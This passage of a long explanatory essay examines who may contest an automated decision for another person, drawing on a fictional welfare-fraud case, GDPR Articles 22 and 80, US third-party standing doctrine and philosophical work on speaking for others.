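# Who should be able to contest an AI system's decision on someone else's behalf

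## What does it mean to contest an AI decision for someone else?

Public authorities, insurers, employers and online platforms use software to make decisions about people, or to pick out whom their staff should examine more closely. Such software can lead to a cut in benefits, a refusal to pay for medical treatment, a closed account, or an abusive post that stays online. The person affected usually has some way to object, at least on paper. Whether anyone else may object for them varies a great deal between countries, areas of law and companies. The objection might come from a daughter, a trade union, a charity that has never met the person, or even a program that files appeals by itself.

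An invented case helps separate the issues. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) describes a project in which researchers from three Italian universities wrote seven hypothetical cases about automated government decisions. They asked legal experts how each would end in the legal systems of ten countries and the European Union. After a workshop in Rome in April 2024, the team reworked the cases so that each could, in theory, arise in all eleven systems.

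In the sixth case, Mr Capone has drawn unemployment benefit from the government of Naboo, a fictional country. The government's data-mining program, the Fraud & Risk Detection System, searches benefit claims for patterns that suggest fraud, and it flags him. He receives a notice asking him to prove that he was unemployed when he drew the benefit. He has no proof, so he now has to repay the money and pay a penalty. According to De Bellis's summary of the facts in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, most of the people the program flags are not nationals of Naboo. Mr Capone belongs to an association, Unemployed People United (UPU), which wants to join his court case to argue that the program discriminates. It asks for the program's code and for records of all the warnings the government has sent.

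Parona (2026), who answers for EU law in *Case 6*, points out that the program only raised a flag and that officials remained responsible for the penalty. No one disputes that Mr Capone lacked the proof. The program may be biased even if he lost the benefit because he was not entitled to it.

Governments have built cruder systems than Naboo's. Michigan introduced one called MiDAS in 2013 and, according to the legal scholar Gilman, used it over two years to accuse more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud with no human involvement. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. Denmark has used nationality directly in a model meant to find people who moved abroad while still drawing benefits. Fortune (2024) reported Amnesty International's finding that 90 percent of the cases opened because of that model turned out not to be fraud. Being investigated is less harmful than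 being falsely accused, but people still had to go through those investigations.

### The basic terms

A decision is an outcome that software produced or helped to produce and that an organisation applies to someone. In the example, it is the order to repay and the penalty. The affected person is the person the decision is about or harms, here Mr Capone. To contest a decision is to ask a body with the power to change it, such as the benefit office itself, a court, an ombudsman or a platform's appeals team, to reconsider and correct it. Complaining to a newspaper may help, but it does not contest the decision in this sense because the newspaper cannot change it. Human review is the reconsideration of an automated decision by a person with authority to change it, so a clerk who only reads out the computer's answer over the telephone is not carrying out a human review.

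A representative is anyone who contests a decision in the affected person's name. If Mr Capone signs a form authorising UPU to file his appeal, that authorisation is called a mandate, and UPU becomes his representative. UPU might instead go to court in its own name, arguing that the program treats unemployed foreigners unfairly. It would then not be a representative in this sense, and the court would ask whether it has standing, the right to have a challenge heard. A court can turn UPU away for lack of standing without looking at how the program works. The experts disagreed on whether UPU would have standing.

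Helping someone contest a decision is different from contesting it for them, and much less controversial. Verboeket and van den Brink, who answered for the Netherlands, note that UPU is free to support Mr Capone financially while he brings the case himself. Such help can have large effects. The Estonian answer in *Case 1* (2026) mentions two Tallinn court judgments of December 2022 from a large group of similar cases, in which each claimant contested a decision about themselves. It attributes the size of the group to the support of one non-governmental organisation.

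### What a challenge can attack and what it can win

Mr Capone will probably want to contest one result. He might use an old letter from an employer to argue that he was out of work in the months in question. UPU cares more about the system or rule that produced the result, and would want to know why so many of the people flagged are foreigners.

The two kinds of challenge suit different kinds of error. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) defines contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively, and lists ways in which an automated decision can go wrong. The data about one individual may be inaccurate or incomplete, or an official may misread an unclear recommendation. Errors like these affect a single case, and the person concerned is often well placed to spot them. Other errors affect every case, because developers may have trained the system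 on biased data or written rules that do not match the law. A probabilistic tool will also get some cases wrong even when everyone has done their job properly. A claimant looking at one letter has little chance of telling a systematic error from bad luck. For example, the over-representation of foreigners in Naboo shows up only in the totals.

Australia's automated recovery of benefit debts shows how one rule can be wrong for thousands of people at once. According to *The Shakedown State*, an essay from the US privacy organisation EPIC, the system took a person's yearly earnings from the tax office, divided them by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefit for the other half, when they earned nothing. The system would divide their 26,000 dollars by 26 and assume they earned 1,000 dollars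 every fortnight. If they had truthfully reported no income while on benefit, it would treat the difference as an overpayment. Each person could use old payslips to contest their own debt, but someone who contested the division by 26 would be contesting all the debts together.

A challenge to a decision and a challenge to the use of the program behind it may have to go to different courts. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that under Dutch law, Mr Capone would contest the repayment order in an administrative court, while a challenge to the use of the program would go to a civil court, because choosing to use a program does not count as a decision under the administrative statute.

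People can also contest a refusal to act. Suppose a neighbour posts Mr Capone's photograph with the caption "benefit cheat". A friend reports the post, but the platform's software finds no breach of the rules and leaves it up. The platform has done nothing to Mr Capone's own account and may never have told him about the report. Formally, its decision is a response to the friend about the neighbour's post, but it harms Mr Capone. The term "affected person" therefore has to cover people whom a decision harms as well as those it names. The problem is simpler when a benefit office's software rejects or ignores an application, because the applicant at least knows they applied.

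Challengers also seek different outcomes. UPU wants information, namely the code and the warning records. Cancelling the repayment order would be a correction. Making Naboo remove the features that single out foreigners, or switch the program off, would change the system. Achieving one of these outcomes does not guarantee the others. The Estonian expert in *Case 6*, Nyman-Metcalf, thinks equality law is unlikely to free Mr Capone from the repayment order, which he would have to contest separately from the discrimination. Conversely, a court could cancel the order because of the employer's letter while Naboo kept running the program unchanged.

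Information is often the hardest of the three to get, though a challenger can sometimes win without it. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The court did not make the state disclose the risk models, but it declared the underlying legislation invalid, partly because without the models it could not check the state's account of how the system worked.

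Correcting individual decisions can lead to changes in the system if somebody counts the corrections. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor the volume and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw. But if the people harmed by a badly flawed system don't challenge its decisions, the system will seem to work well.

### Five kinds of challenger

The people and things that might step in for Mr Capone differ mainly in where their authority comes from.

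- A chosen representative acts because the affected person asked. This could be Mr Capone's lawyer, a friend who is good with forms, or UPU once he has signed a mandate.
- A relative or carer acts out of a personal tie, often with no document to show for it. If Mr Capone were unconscious in hospital, his sister might write to the benefit office before the deadline passed.
- An organisation acts for its members or for a purpose set out in its statutes. UPU would be doing this if it sued over the treatment of unemployed foreigners in general.
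- A stranger has neither a mandate nor a tie. Someone who comes across the "benefit cheat" post and reports it is a stranger, and so is a researcher who notices the pattern in Naboo's figures and complains to a regulator.
- Software can prepare and file challenges with little human work on each one. A program might read every repayment order that its users upload and send off an objection whenever it finds a likely error.

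These kinds of challenger overlap. A daughter with a power of attorney is both a relative and a chosen representative, and a lawyer may use software to draft a hundred appeals in an afternoon. Software differs from the others because a person or organisation always runs it, and any authority it has must come from them or from the affected person. It is on the list mainly because its scale and speed change what a body receiving the challenges has to handle.

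### The right to contest in data-protection law

The best-known general right to contest an automated decision is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Article 22 bans organisations from subjecting a person to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

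Mr Capone probably could not rely on Article 22(3) directly. A state benefit would normally fall under the exception for decisions that a law authorises, so he would have to look for safeguards in Naboo's legislation. Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, whereas officials wrote to him and acted on his missing proof. Human involvement does not always rule out Article 22, however. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The program's flag might therefore fall within Article 22 if officials did little more than follow it, but an order based on absent documents seems a weaker candidate.

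The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. The new rules let organisations automate decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits where sensitive data are involved. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, an organisation that takes a significant decision by solely automated means must tell the person about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

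Under *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, the reviewer should have the authority and discretion to alter the decision, understand the system's limitations, and consider both the data the system used and any new evidence from the person. The organisation has one month to act on a request and may take two more if the request is complex. The ICO explains that occasional spot checks do not meet the duty, because human intervention is something the person actively asks for.

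Article 22(3) and Article 22C both give their rights only to "the data subject", the person the data are about. Mr Capone's friend, who reported the post, therefore has no rights under either article. Other provisions let some third parties act, notably Article 80 of the GDPR, which covers certain non-profit bodies.

### Why affected people often do not contest

A right to contest a decision that only the affected person can use helps only people who are able and willing to use it. The available figures suggest that few people do. KFF (2025), a US health-policy research organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* that people with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 percent of the in-network claims that their insurers had denied. That rate is very low for decisions about medical bills, although it covers denials by staff as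 well as by software, and some of the denials were surely correct or too small to bother with.

People often do not know that there is anything to contest. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined a European city that investigates hundreds of welfare recipients a year because an automated system flagged them, and reported that few of them realise it. Landau and colleagues call notice a prerequisite for contestability. They want agencies to tell the public before adopting a system, so that people can challenge the whole system early, and to tell each individual when automation played a part in their case.

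Others know about a decision but cannot contest it themselves because of illness, disability, age or language. Idaho used a formula, which it treated as a trade secret, to set the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. After a class action, a federal court required the state to ensure that everyone in the programme had a suitable representative to help them challenge the results, according to the US answer in *Case 6*. The court evidently did not think that access to the formula alone would be enough.

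Many more people don't appeal because they lack the money or time. Landau and colleagues observe that low-income people in particular often cannot afford a lawyer, that free legal services have severely limited capacity, and that an appeal requires paperwork and time away from work or caring for others. Paying a small debt may be cheaper than appealing it, even for someone who is sure the debt is wrong.

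Fear is harder to measure, but some possible causes are clear. During the Australian debt recovery, the responsible minister threatened to jail people who failed to pay, according to EPIC. Someone in Mr Capone's position already faces a fraud allegation, and as a foreigner he may worry that a dispute with the government will count against him when he next needs a residence permit.

Finally, the affected person may have died. The GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, although member states may make their own rules for such data. If Mr Capone died a week after the order arrived, his family might still have to deal with the debt, but they could not invoke Article 22(3) on his behalf.

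## Why do courts usually refuse to let one person argue another's rights, and when do they allow it?

Federal courts in the United States normally let people argue only that a law or an official has violated their own rights. An exception called third-party standing lets someone argue that another person's rights were violated, and the Supreme Court's rulings on it are unusually detailed. The leading cases involve doctors, defence lawyers and a man on trial for murder. None involves an algorithm, but in each one the judges had to decide what it meant that the person whose rights were at stake had not come to court. The same problem arises when someone contests an automated decision for a person who has not objected to it.

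### Why the rule exists

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Singleton v. Wulff* (1976) contains the standard explanation of why courts usually refuse to let one person argue another's rights. Missouri's Medicaid programme, which pays for low-income people's medical care, covered an abortion only if it was "medically indicated". Two doctors who performed abortions that did not meet this condition for Medicaid patients sued the official who had refused all their applications for payment. They wanted to argue that the exclusion violated their patients' constitutional rights as well as their own.

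All nine justices agreed that the doctors had a stake of their own, because the state would have to pay them if they won. The harder question was whether they could also rely on their patients' rights. Justice Harry Blackmun gave two reasons for courts to hesitate. First, the people who hold the rights may not want to assert them, or may be able to enjoy them whatever happens in the case, so a ruling may be unnecessary. Second, they are usually the best advocates of their own rights, and courts depend on good advocacy. Blackmun added that rights-holders may prefer to make the argument themselves, since the ruling will bind them as precedent. If an outsider argues a weak case without being asked, that precedent can do them lasting harm.

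Later opinions put more weight on the right-holder's choice. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kowalski v. Tesmer* (2004), Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the rule assumes the person with the right has the appropriate incentive "to challenge (or not challenge)" what the government does. On this view, courts should respect a decision not to challenge the government as much as a decision to challenge it. The Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) connects standing in general with the autonomy of the people a ruling is most likely to affect. The Court unanimously ruled that doctors who opposed abortion lacked standing to challenge the regulator's looser rules on an abortion drug. It did so because the doctors had no injury of their own, but the concern for autonomy fits third-party claims even better.

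### The three requirements

In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court set three requirements for the exception. The person suing must have suffered an injury of their own and have a close relation to the person whose rights they assert, and something must hinder that person from protecting their own interests.

Larry Joe Powers, a white man, was on trial in Ohio for murder. The prosecutor used seven of ten peremptory challenges, which remove potential jurors without a stated reason, on black people. Powers objected each time and lost. After his conviction, he argued that the prosecutor had violated the equal-protection rights of the excluded jurors.

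The Supreme Court let Powers make the argument. It found that he was injured because racial selection casts doubt on the fairness of a trial. He and the jurors had met only during jury selection, but the majority relied on their shared interest in removing discrimination from the courtroom. Powers was also motivated to argue for the jurors' rights, because proof of discrimination could overturn his conviction.

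The discussion of hindrance carries over best to automated decisions. Excluded jurors already had a legal right to sue but almost never used it. The first such case reached the Supreme Court nearly a century after the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection. A juror cannot speak up during selection, would struggle to show that the same thing will happen again, and has little money at stake compared with the cost of a lawsuit. The Court accepted that these practical barriers were enough. Someone wrongly charged a small sum by a program is in much the same position.

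Justice Antonin Scalia objected that defendants had won the Court's earlier equal-protection cases because the state had wronged them personally by excluding jurors of their own race. The majority answered that racial exclusion also wrongs the jurors, whatever the defendant's race. Scalia's point still matters outside jury selection, because a court that concentrates on who has the motive to argue can lose sight of whose rights are at issue.

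### How much hindrance is enough?

In *Singleton*, the justices disagreed sharply about the last requirement. Blackmun readily found a close relation between doctor and patient, because a woman cannot safely have an abortion without a doctor and a poor woman cannot easily have one unless somebody pays the doctor. He also saw two obstacles to a patient suing for herself. She might not want the publicity, and her claim would be out of date within months, once the pregnancy was over.

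Blackmun admitted that patients could get around both obstacles. They could sue under a pseudonym, and courts already made an exception for claims that expire quickly but keep recurring. But he argued that a patient who sued this way would already be representing many other women, so little would be lost by letting a doctor represent them instead.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for four justices, called the obstacles "chimerical" because the Court regularly heard cases from women using pseudonyms. He read the precedents as letting an outsider step in only when a suit by the rights-holder was "in all practicable terms impossible". He also feared that any service provider would soon claim its customers' rights in order to attack a welfare rule that cost it money.

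Blackmun replied that earlier cases had not required impossibility. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), for example, a civil-rights organisation resisted an order to hand over its members' names by asserting their right to remain anonymous. Blackmun noted that the members could have claimed this right themselves without losing their anonymity by suing under pseudonyms. As for Powell's fear, few providers have both a confidential relationship like a doctor's and clients whose claims expire so fast. Neither side had a majority on this point. Justice John Paul Stevens cast the fifth vote for the doctors only because they also had money at stake and claimed rights of their own.

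### Conflicts of interest

A challenger can have a close relation to the rights-holder and still want something different. This became the main dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *June Medical Services L. L. C. v. Russo* (2020). Louisiana required abortion doctors to hold admitting privileges at a hospital within thirty miles, and clinics and doctors sued, asserting their patients' rights. The trial court found that the law would leave one clinic with one doctor for the roughly 10,000 women who sought abortions in the state each year.

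Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the clinics had a financial interest in avoiding regulation, while their patients had an interest in rules that protect their health. He compared the case with one in which a father tried to assert his daughter's right not to hear the words "under God" at school, although her mother said the girl had no objection. Alito also doubted that the doctors had a close relationship with their patients, noting that one had testified that the surgical procedure took two or three minutes and another had performed 64 abortions in two days.

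Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four justices, answered that the Court had often let plaintiffs challenge a law on behalf of people the state said it protected. For example, it had let a shop challenge a ban on selling beer to young men, which the state defended as a measure for their safety. The Louisiana law regulated the doctors and threatened them with penalties, so they had every reason to argue well, and they knew most about the burden of complying. Breyer also noted that the state had told the trial court that the doctors' standing was not in question, and had changed its position more than five years later. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that the doctors had standing, which made a majority.

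Breyer's reply shows that the doctors were motivated and well informed, but it is weaker evidence that their patients wanted the same thing. Alito was right that a court should not have to decide whether a safety rule is useless before deciding who may challenge it. As a safeguard, courts could hear from people who disagree with the challenger.

The two abortion cases, unlike *Powers*, are now weaker precedents. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* revoked the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, as *Standing Beyond Reason* (2025) recounts, so doctors can no longer assert it for their patients. The *Dobbs* majority also criticized the Court's earlier abortion rulings for ignoring the doctrine of third-party standing.

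### Lawyers without clients

In *Kowalski*, the Supreme Court refused to let lawyers argue the rights of future clients. After Michigan amended its constitution in 1994, people who pleaded guilty could appeal only with a court's permission, and several judges stopped appointing free lawyers for those appeals. The legislature then wrote the practice into a statute. Two lawyers who took such appointments sued, together with three defendants who could not afford a lawyer. The lower courts dismissed the defendants' claims because the defendants could raise them in their own criminal cases, which left the lawyers arguing for clients they had not yet met.

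The Supreme Court ruled against the two lawyers by six votes to three. Lawyers had won third-party standing before on behalf of known clients, but these two had "no relationship at all" with the people they spoke for. The majority also found that the defendants were not sufficiently hindered from asserting their own rights, since some had sought permission to appeal without a lawyer. Rehnquist asked why the two had not helped the defendants in state court, if a lawyer was all they needed. He also worried that the same argument would let a lawyer who specialised in Social Security attack any new benefit regulation in the name of a hypothetical claimant.

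Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent is largely about what a person must do to appeal. About seven in ten prison inmates fell into the lowest two of five literacy levels, at which people struggle to write a short letter about an error on a credit card bill. Michigan gave defendants 21 days to file five copies of an application and told them on the form to "state the law that supports your position". A few managed it, but in Ginsburg's view that proved little about the rest. She answered Rehnquist's question by saying that while the lawyers helped a few people one at a time, thousands more would go without. She added that a benefit claimant could hire a lawyer to attack a new regulation, whereas the Michigan rule took away the help people needed to attack it.

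As evidence that defendants could manage alone, the majority had cited a pending petition that Antonio Halbert filed without a lawyer. Halbert won in 2005, when the Court held that poor defendants in his position are entitled to an appointed lawyer, according to Dannenberg in *Michigan Plea Bargainers Have Right to Counsel On Appeal*. So a rights-holder did bring the claim, as Rehnquist had predicted. But the ruling came about eleven years after the constitutional amendment, and one successful appeal is little evidence of how many other defendants gave up.

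### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent rulings have changed the requirement of a personal injury, and what a winner can get, more than the requirements of a close relation and a hindrance. In *Bost v. Illinois*, the Court held by seven votes to two that candidates may challenge the rules for counting votes because they have their own interest in those rules, according to Good Morning America's *Supreme Court gives candidates more room to challenge election rules* (2026). SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett preferred the narrower ground that Bost had to spend extra money on poll observers.

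In April 2026 the Court decided unanimously for First Choice Women's Resource Centers. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed the organisation for documents with donors' personal information (Faegre Drinker, 2026). First Choice could sue because the demand had already injured its own right of association, according to Mealey's *In Unanimous Reversal, High Court Finds Injury To Associational Rights* (2026). The facts resemble *NAACP v. Alabama*, but First Choice did not need to argue anyone else's rights to get into court. A challenger who can show an injury to its own rights avoids the questions about relation and hindrance.

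*Trump v. CASA* may matter more for automated systems. The Court held in June 2025 that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. CASA, Inc* (2025) reports that an order may go only as far as necessary to give complete relief to the plaintiffs who have standing. If one claimant persuades a federal judge that a formula like Australia's division by 26 is unlawful, the agency may have to stop using it on that claimant but may keep using it on everyone else, unless they join a class action or sue too.

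This makes it more attractive to sue for many people at once. In his separate opinion in *CASA*, quoted by Fox News (2025), Alito warned that states would sue on behalf of their residents to win broader orders than any resident could, and he asked judges to examine such suits carefully. Justice Clarence Thomas would go further. He wrote in *Kowalski* that people with no right of their own at stake should perhaps never litigate someone else's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Takes Aim at Associational Standing* reports that he repeated his opposition in 2024 and also questioned whether organisations should be able to sue for their members.

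Congress's power to relax the rule is partly unsettled. *As Prudence Might Dictate* (2021) notes that in 2014 the Court expressly declined to say whether the limits on third-party standing come from the Constitution, from statute or from judges' own caution. If they come from caution, as Powell assumed in *Singleton*, Congress can let someone argue for third parties or even for the public, but the Constitution would still require that person to have an injury of their own. Ombudsmen, benefit offices and platform appeals teams are not bound by that constitutional requirement and can hear whomever their rules allow.

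### The ethics of speaking for someone else

The philosopher Linda Alcoff has asked what a spokesperson owes the people spoken for, apart from any court's rules. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), she argued that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how listeners receive them. A comfortable outsider who describes the needs of a poorer group may get them wrong, and even an accurate description can strengthen the impression that the group cannot speak for itself. Alcoff gives the example of Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a book fair in Montreal, Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over" because her books were making it harder for them to be heard, and she agreed.

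Alcoff rejects speaking only for oneself as a general policy, though it might seem safest. Someone who keeps quiet about a wrong they are well placed to expose has also made a choice, and the people who suffer the wrong bear the consequences. She asks would-be speakers to examine why they want to speak, consider how their own position shapes what they say, stay answerable for it, and look at its actual effects. A charity could pass the first three checks but fail the last. If its badly prepared complaint lets an agency announce that an independent body has looked at the program and found nothing, the people affected are worse off than before.

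Wendy Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024) is about people who speak for a group although nobody elected or appointed them. She calls them informal political representatives and argues that their audience gives them the role. A person can acquire it without wanting it, when officials or journalists start to treat their words as the group's view. If Naboo's benefit office invites UPU to a meeting as the voice of the unemployed, UPU gains influence that most unemployed people never gave it. UPU might then settle for clearer warning letters when many of them would have wanted the program switched off.

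Salkin accepts unelected spokespeople, since they may be the only way for a marginalised group to get a hearing. But she holds that they have duties to treat the group as democratically as possible and to pursue justice on its behalf. UPU cannot consult thousands of people whose names it does not know, but it can ask those it does reach, publish its demands, and tell the office when its members disagree. These steps do not amount to consent, but they give the people spoken for a chance to object to their spokesperson.

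### When people do not know that software judged them

The worry that rights-holders may not want a claim made rests on the assumption that people who care about a right will come forward to defend it. Blackmun accepted that this assumption fails when there is a genuine obstacle, and not knowing about a decision is about as complete an obstacle as there could be. The jurors in *Powers* at least saw the prosecutor send them home. Few of the welfare recipients in the city that Lighthouse Reports examined knew that a system had picked them for investigation, so nobody can tell from their silence whether they accept it.

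An opponent could answer that people who do not know should be told, so that they can decide for themselves. Rehnquist's question to the Michigan lawyers made much the same point. UPU could write to everyone the program flagged and help those who want to appeal. This works well when the outsider can find the people concerned, and it respects their choice better than a suit without them would. But if only the agency has the list, the agency controls who learns that its program may be faulty. A court could solve this by ordering the agency to forward UPU's letter without revealing any names.

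Even people who received perfect notice would have little reason to act on a small loss. *Powers* treats this weak incentive as a hindrance in its own right, although after *Kowalski* a court might well require more.

### When the error shows only across many cases

The claim that people are their own best advocates holds for Mr Capone when the question is his work history. But an association or a researcher with the totals can argue better than he can about whether the program flags foreigners too often.

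Better evidence does not get them into a US federal court, however. A researcher who notices the pattern has suffered no injury, so the case fails before a judge considers the researcher's relation to the people affected or what hinders those people from suing. The closest modern match to *Singleton* would be a doctor whom a state Medicaid programme refuses to pay because its software rejected a patient's treatment. The doctor loses money, knows the patient, and may learn of the refusal when the patient is too ill to contest it. But the doctor also profits from treatment the patient does not need, so Alito's objection applies here too.

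Conflicts can arise inside the affected group too. Suppose an insurer's program approves most claims within seconds and wrongly refuses some. A patients' group that gets the program suspended helps the people it refused but leaves everyone else waiting weeks for a member of staff. Evidence that the program makes errors does not settle what to do about them. The body hearing the challenge can resolve much of this conflict by inviting people who disagree to take part and by choosing a narrower remedy, such as having staff recheck only the refusals. But an outsider has a stronger claim to be heard on whether the program is wrong than on what should replace it.

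### When the person has decided not to object

Suppose that Mr Capone read the notice, understood it and paid. Both of Blackmun's reasons apply in full. Mr Capone has chosen to pay rather than appeal, and he may know things that an outsider does not. For example, he may have done a few weeks of undeclared work, and a well-meaning stranger's appeal could lead the office to look into other months and decide that he owes more.

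The person's silence might also come from fear, as it may have done in Australia when a minister threatened debtors with jail, and then it is hardly a free choice. But an outsider can only tell fear from indifference by asking him, and could ask for a mandate at the same time. If he is too frightened to sign one, he probably does not want anyone to appeal in his name.

Privacy can count for or against letting one person argue another's rights. In *Singleton* it counted in favour of the doctors, because they could attack the Medicaid rule without identifying any patient. An appeal against Mr Capone's repayment order, however, would have to discuss his jobs, his income and the accusation against him. UPU can still argue, without mentioning him, that the program singles out foreigners. His refusal lets him control how his own case is used, but he cannot decide for the other people the program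 flagged, some of whom may badly want the program corrected.

A challenge to the whole program could still affect him if the office responded by reopening every file. The order that ends the case can prevent this by letting people decline to have their file reopened and barring the office from increasing anyone's debt as a result of the review.

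## How can a person authorise someone else to contest?

A person's consent removes most of the worries about someone else arguing their rights, and the remaining problems are largely practical. The affected person has to decide what the representative may do, and the organisation that made the decision has to check that the authorisation is genuine. It also has to be clear who receives the answer and when the authorisation ends.

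Article 22(3) of the GDPR probably does not cover Mr Capone's benefit case, so suppose instead that he applies online for a loan and the lender's software refuses him with no staff involved. The software used an old record that lists him as unemployed, although he has since found a job. The lender relies on the contract exception, so Mr Capone can contest the refusal under Article 22(3). He would rather not write the letter himself, and UPU, a privacy charity and a friend who is good with forms have all offered to write it for him.

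### What Article 80(1) covers

Article 80(1) of the GDPR gives people the right to mandate a non-profit body to act for them. The body must be properly constituted under the law of a member state, have public-interest objectives in its statutes, and be active in protecting people's rights over their personal data. The privacy charity should qualify easily. UPU would have to show that it works on data protection as well as unemployment. Neither the friend nor a for-profit claims company qualifies.

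On Mr Capone's behalf, a qualifying body can complain to a data-protection regulator (Article 77), challenge the regulator's binding decision in court (Article 78) and sue the lender (Article 79). It can also claim compensation for him (Article 82), but only where national law allows this. Recital 142 of the GDPR, an explanatory passage quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited v Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände* (2022), describes much the same powers.

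This list does not include the right, under Article 22(3), to contest a decision with the organisation that made it. The charity can therefore ask a regulator whether the lender broke the law, but Article 80(1) does not entitle it to ask the lender to reconsider the loan. A regulator would examine how the lender handled Mr Capone's data, but would not normally decide whether he should get the money. A complaint could also easily outlast his need for it, whereas a letter to the lender with a recent payslip might solve the problem in a week.

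Gianclaudio Malgieri, a law scholar at Leiden, criticises this limit in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it* (2026), a collection of proposed GDPR amendments by Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues. He objects that Article 80 lets representatives act only after something has gone wrong, through complaints and lawsuits, and doesn't cover exercising other rights collectively, including protection from automated decisions. His redraft would let people mandate a non-profit to exercise any of the rights in Articles 15 to 22. It would also let these bodies negotiate with companies before processing starts, and oblige member states to fund them. Malgieri rates the change as "serious". The redraft would remove the doubt about the charity's letter but would not help the friend, since it still covers only non-profit bodies.

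### Can a representative write to the decision-maker anyway?

A lender that wanted to ignore the charity's letter could argue that lawmakers who listed four rights meant to exclude the others. *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026), a UK government consultation paper on services that exercise people's data rights for them, says the UK's version of the GDPR doesn't explicitly let people delegate their rights over automated decisions. The same is true of their rights to access, correct or erase their data, or move it to another service. The paper reports that some data controllers, the organisations that decide how and why to use personal data, cite this ambiguity when they reject requests from intermediaries.

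The opposite reading has better support. People can generally appoint someone to write letters and make requests for them unless a rule forbids it, and the GDPR contains no such rule. But courts and regulators often restrict who may appear before them, which would explain why Article 80(1) covers complaints and lawsuits but not letters to companies.

Giannopoulou, Ausloos and colleagues (2022), in *Intermediating data rights exercises*, also conclude that people can mandate others to exercise their data rights. They see no conflict between this and the rights being inalienable. Mr Capone does not give his right away by letting the charity use it, just as he does not give away his vote by appointing a proxy. They concede that the GDPR "neither rejects nor explicitly condones" the practice (passage reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Data Rights*, 2022). They would fill the gap with contract law and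 fiduciary duties, which are the duties of loyalty owed by people who manage someone else's affairs. They also want institutional safeguards, because the affected person is vulnerable to the intermediary as well as to the company.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection regulators, accepts representatives for at least one right, the right of access, which lets people obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) state that a third party may make the request, for example as a proxy or a child's guardian, or through an online portal. The GDPR does not regulate how representatives prove their authority to act, so this depends on national laws on legal representation, such as powers of attorney. The EDPB's short public summary, *Right of access* (2025), also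 states that third parties may make requests.

The Board has not said the same about Article 22(3) in these guidelines, so the charity would have to argue by analogy. The analogy is a good one because the guidelines treat Articles 11 and 12 of the GDPR, which contain the rules on identifying people, as conditions for all the data-subject rights. It would also be odd if Mr Capone could send someone to collect his whole file but not to point out an error in it. The right to express "his or her point of view" is the hardest part of Article 22(3) to delegate. The charity can pass on Mr Capone's views, but it should get them from him and keep them separate from its own arguments.

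The UK may legislate to settle the matter. One option in the consultation would amend the UK GDPR so that people could expressly delegate all the rights in this group, including those over automated decisions, although the government's main interest is portability. Other options include a register of approved intermediaries, a code of practice and new guidance from the regulator. The government doubts that guidance would be enough, because earlier guidance did not change controllers' behaviour as intended. An amendment would remove controllers' legal excuse for refusing, but the government expects it would do little to build trust between organisations and intermediaries.

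A representative in the UK has an indirect option, because the UK government lists the right to complain to the data controller itself among those that people have explicit permission to delegate. If a lender refused to have a person reconsider Mr Capone's application, a qualifying body could complain to the lender about that refusal. But the complaint would concern a breach of data-protection law, so the lender could answer it properly and still refuse the loan.

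### What the mandate should say

A short form might read "I authorise the charity to act for me". That leaves open whether the charity may see Mr Capone's file, accept a smaller loan on his behalf or drop the matter. A better form would name the decision, list the steps the charity may take and leave the important choices to him.

The EDPB expects an organisation to be able to show that the representative had authority both to make the request and to receive the information. Mr Capone may be happy for the charity to prove that he has a job but not for it to learn about his missed payments. If he limits the mandate in this way, the lender may reply that it refused him because of those payments, and the charity could not argue the point unless he extended the mandate.

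Contesting a decision often starts with an access request. Worker Info Exchange, which the UK government gives as an example, submits access requests for gig-economy workers so that they can challenge unfair practices or automated decisions. If an app cuts off a driver's work, the driver may not know what to contest until the data arrive. A mandate that covers only the challenge would leave the representative without the data needed to make it.

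A signature also does not prove that the person signed freely. The UK government mentions a risk of "coercive delegation". A landlord might make a tenant sign over the handling of a benefit dispute, or a claims company might bury a broad authorisation in its terms. An organisation that receives a mandate can seldom detect this from the document. Asking the affected person through a channel the representative does not control gives them a chance to report any pressure or misunderstanding.

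### Who proves the mandate and who gets the answer

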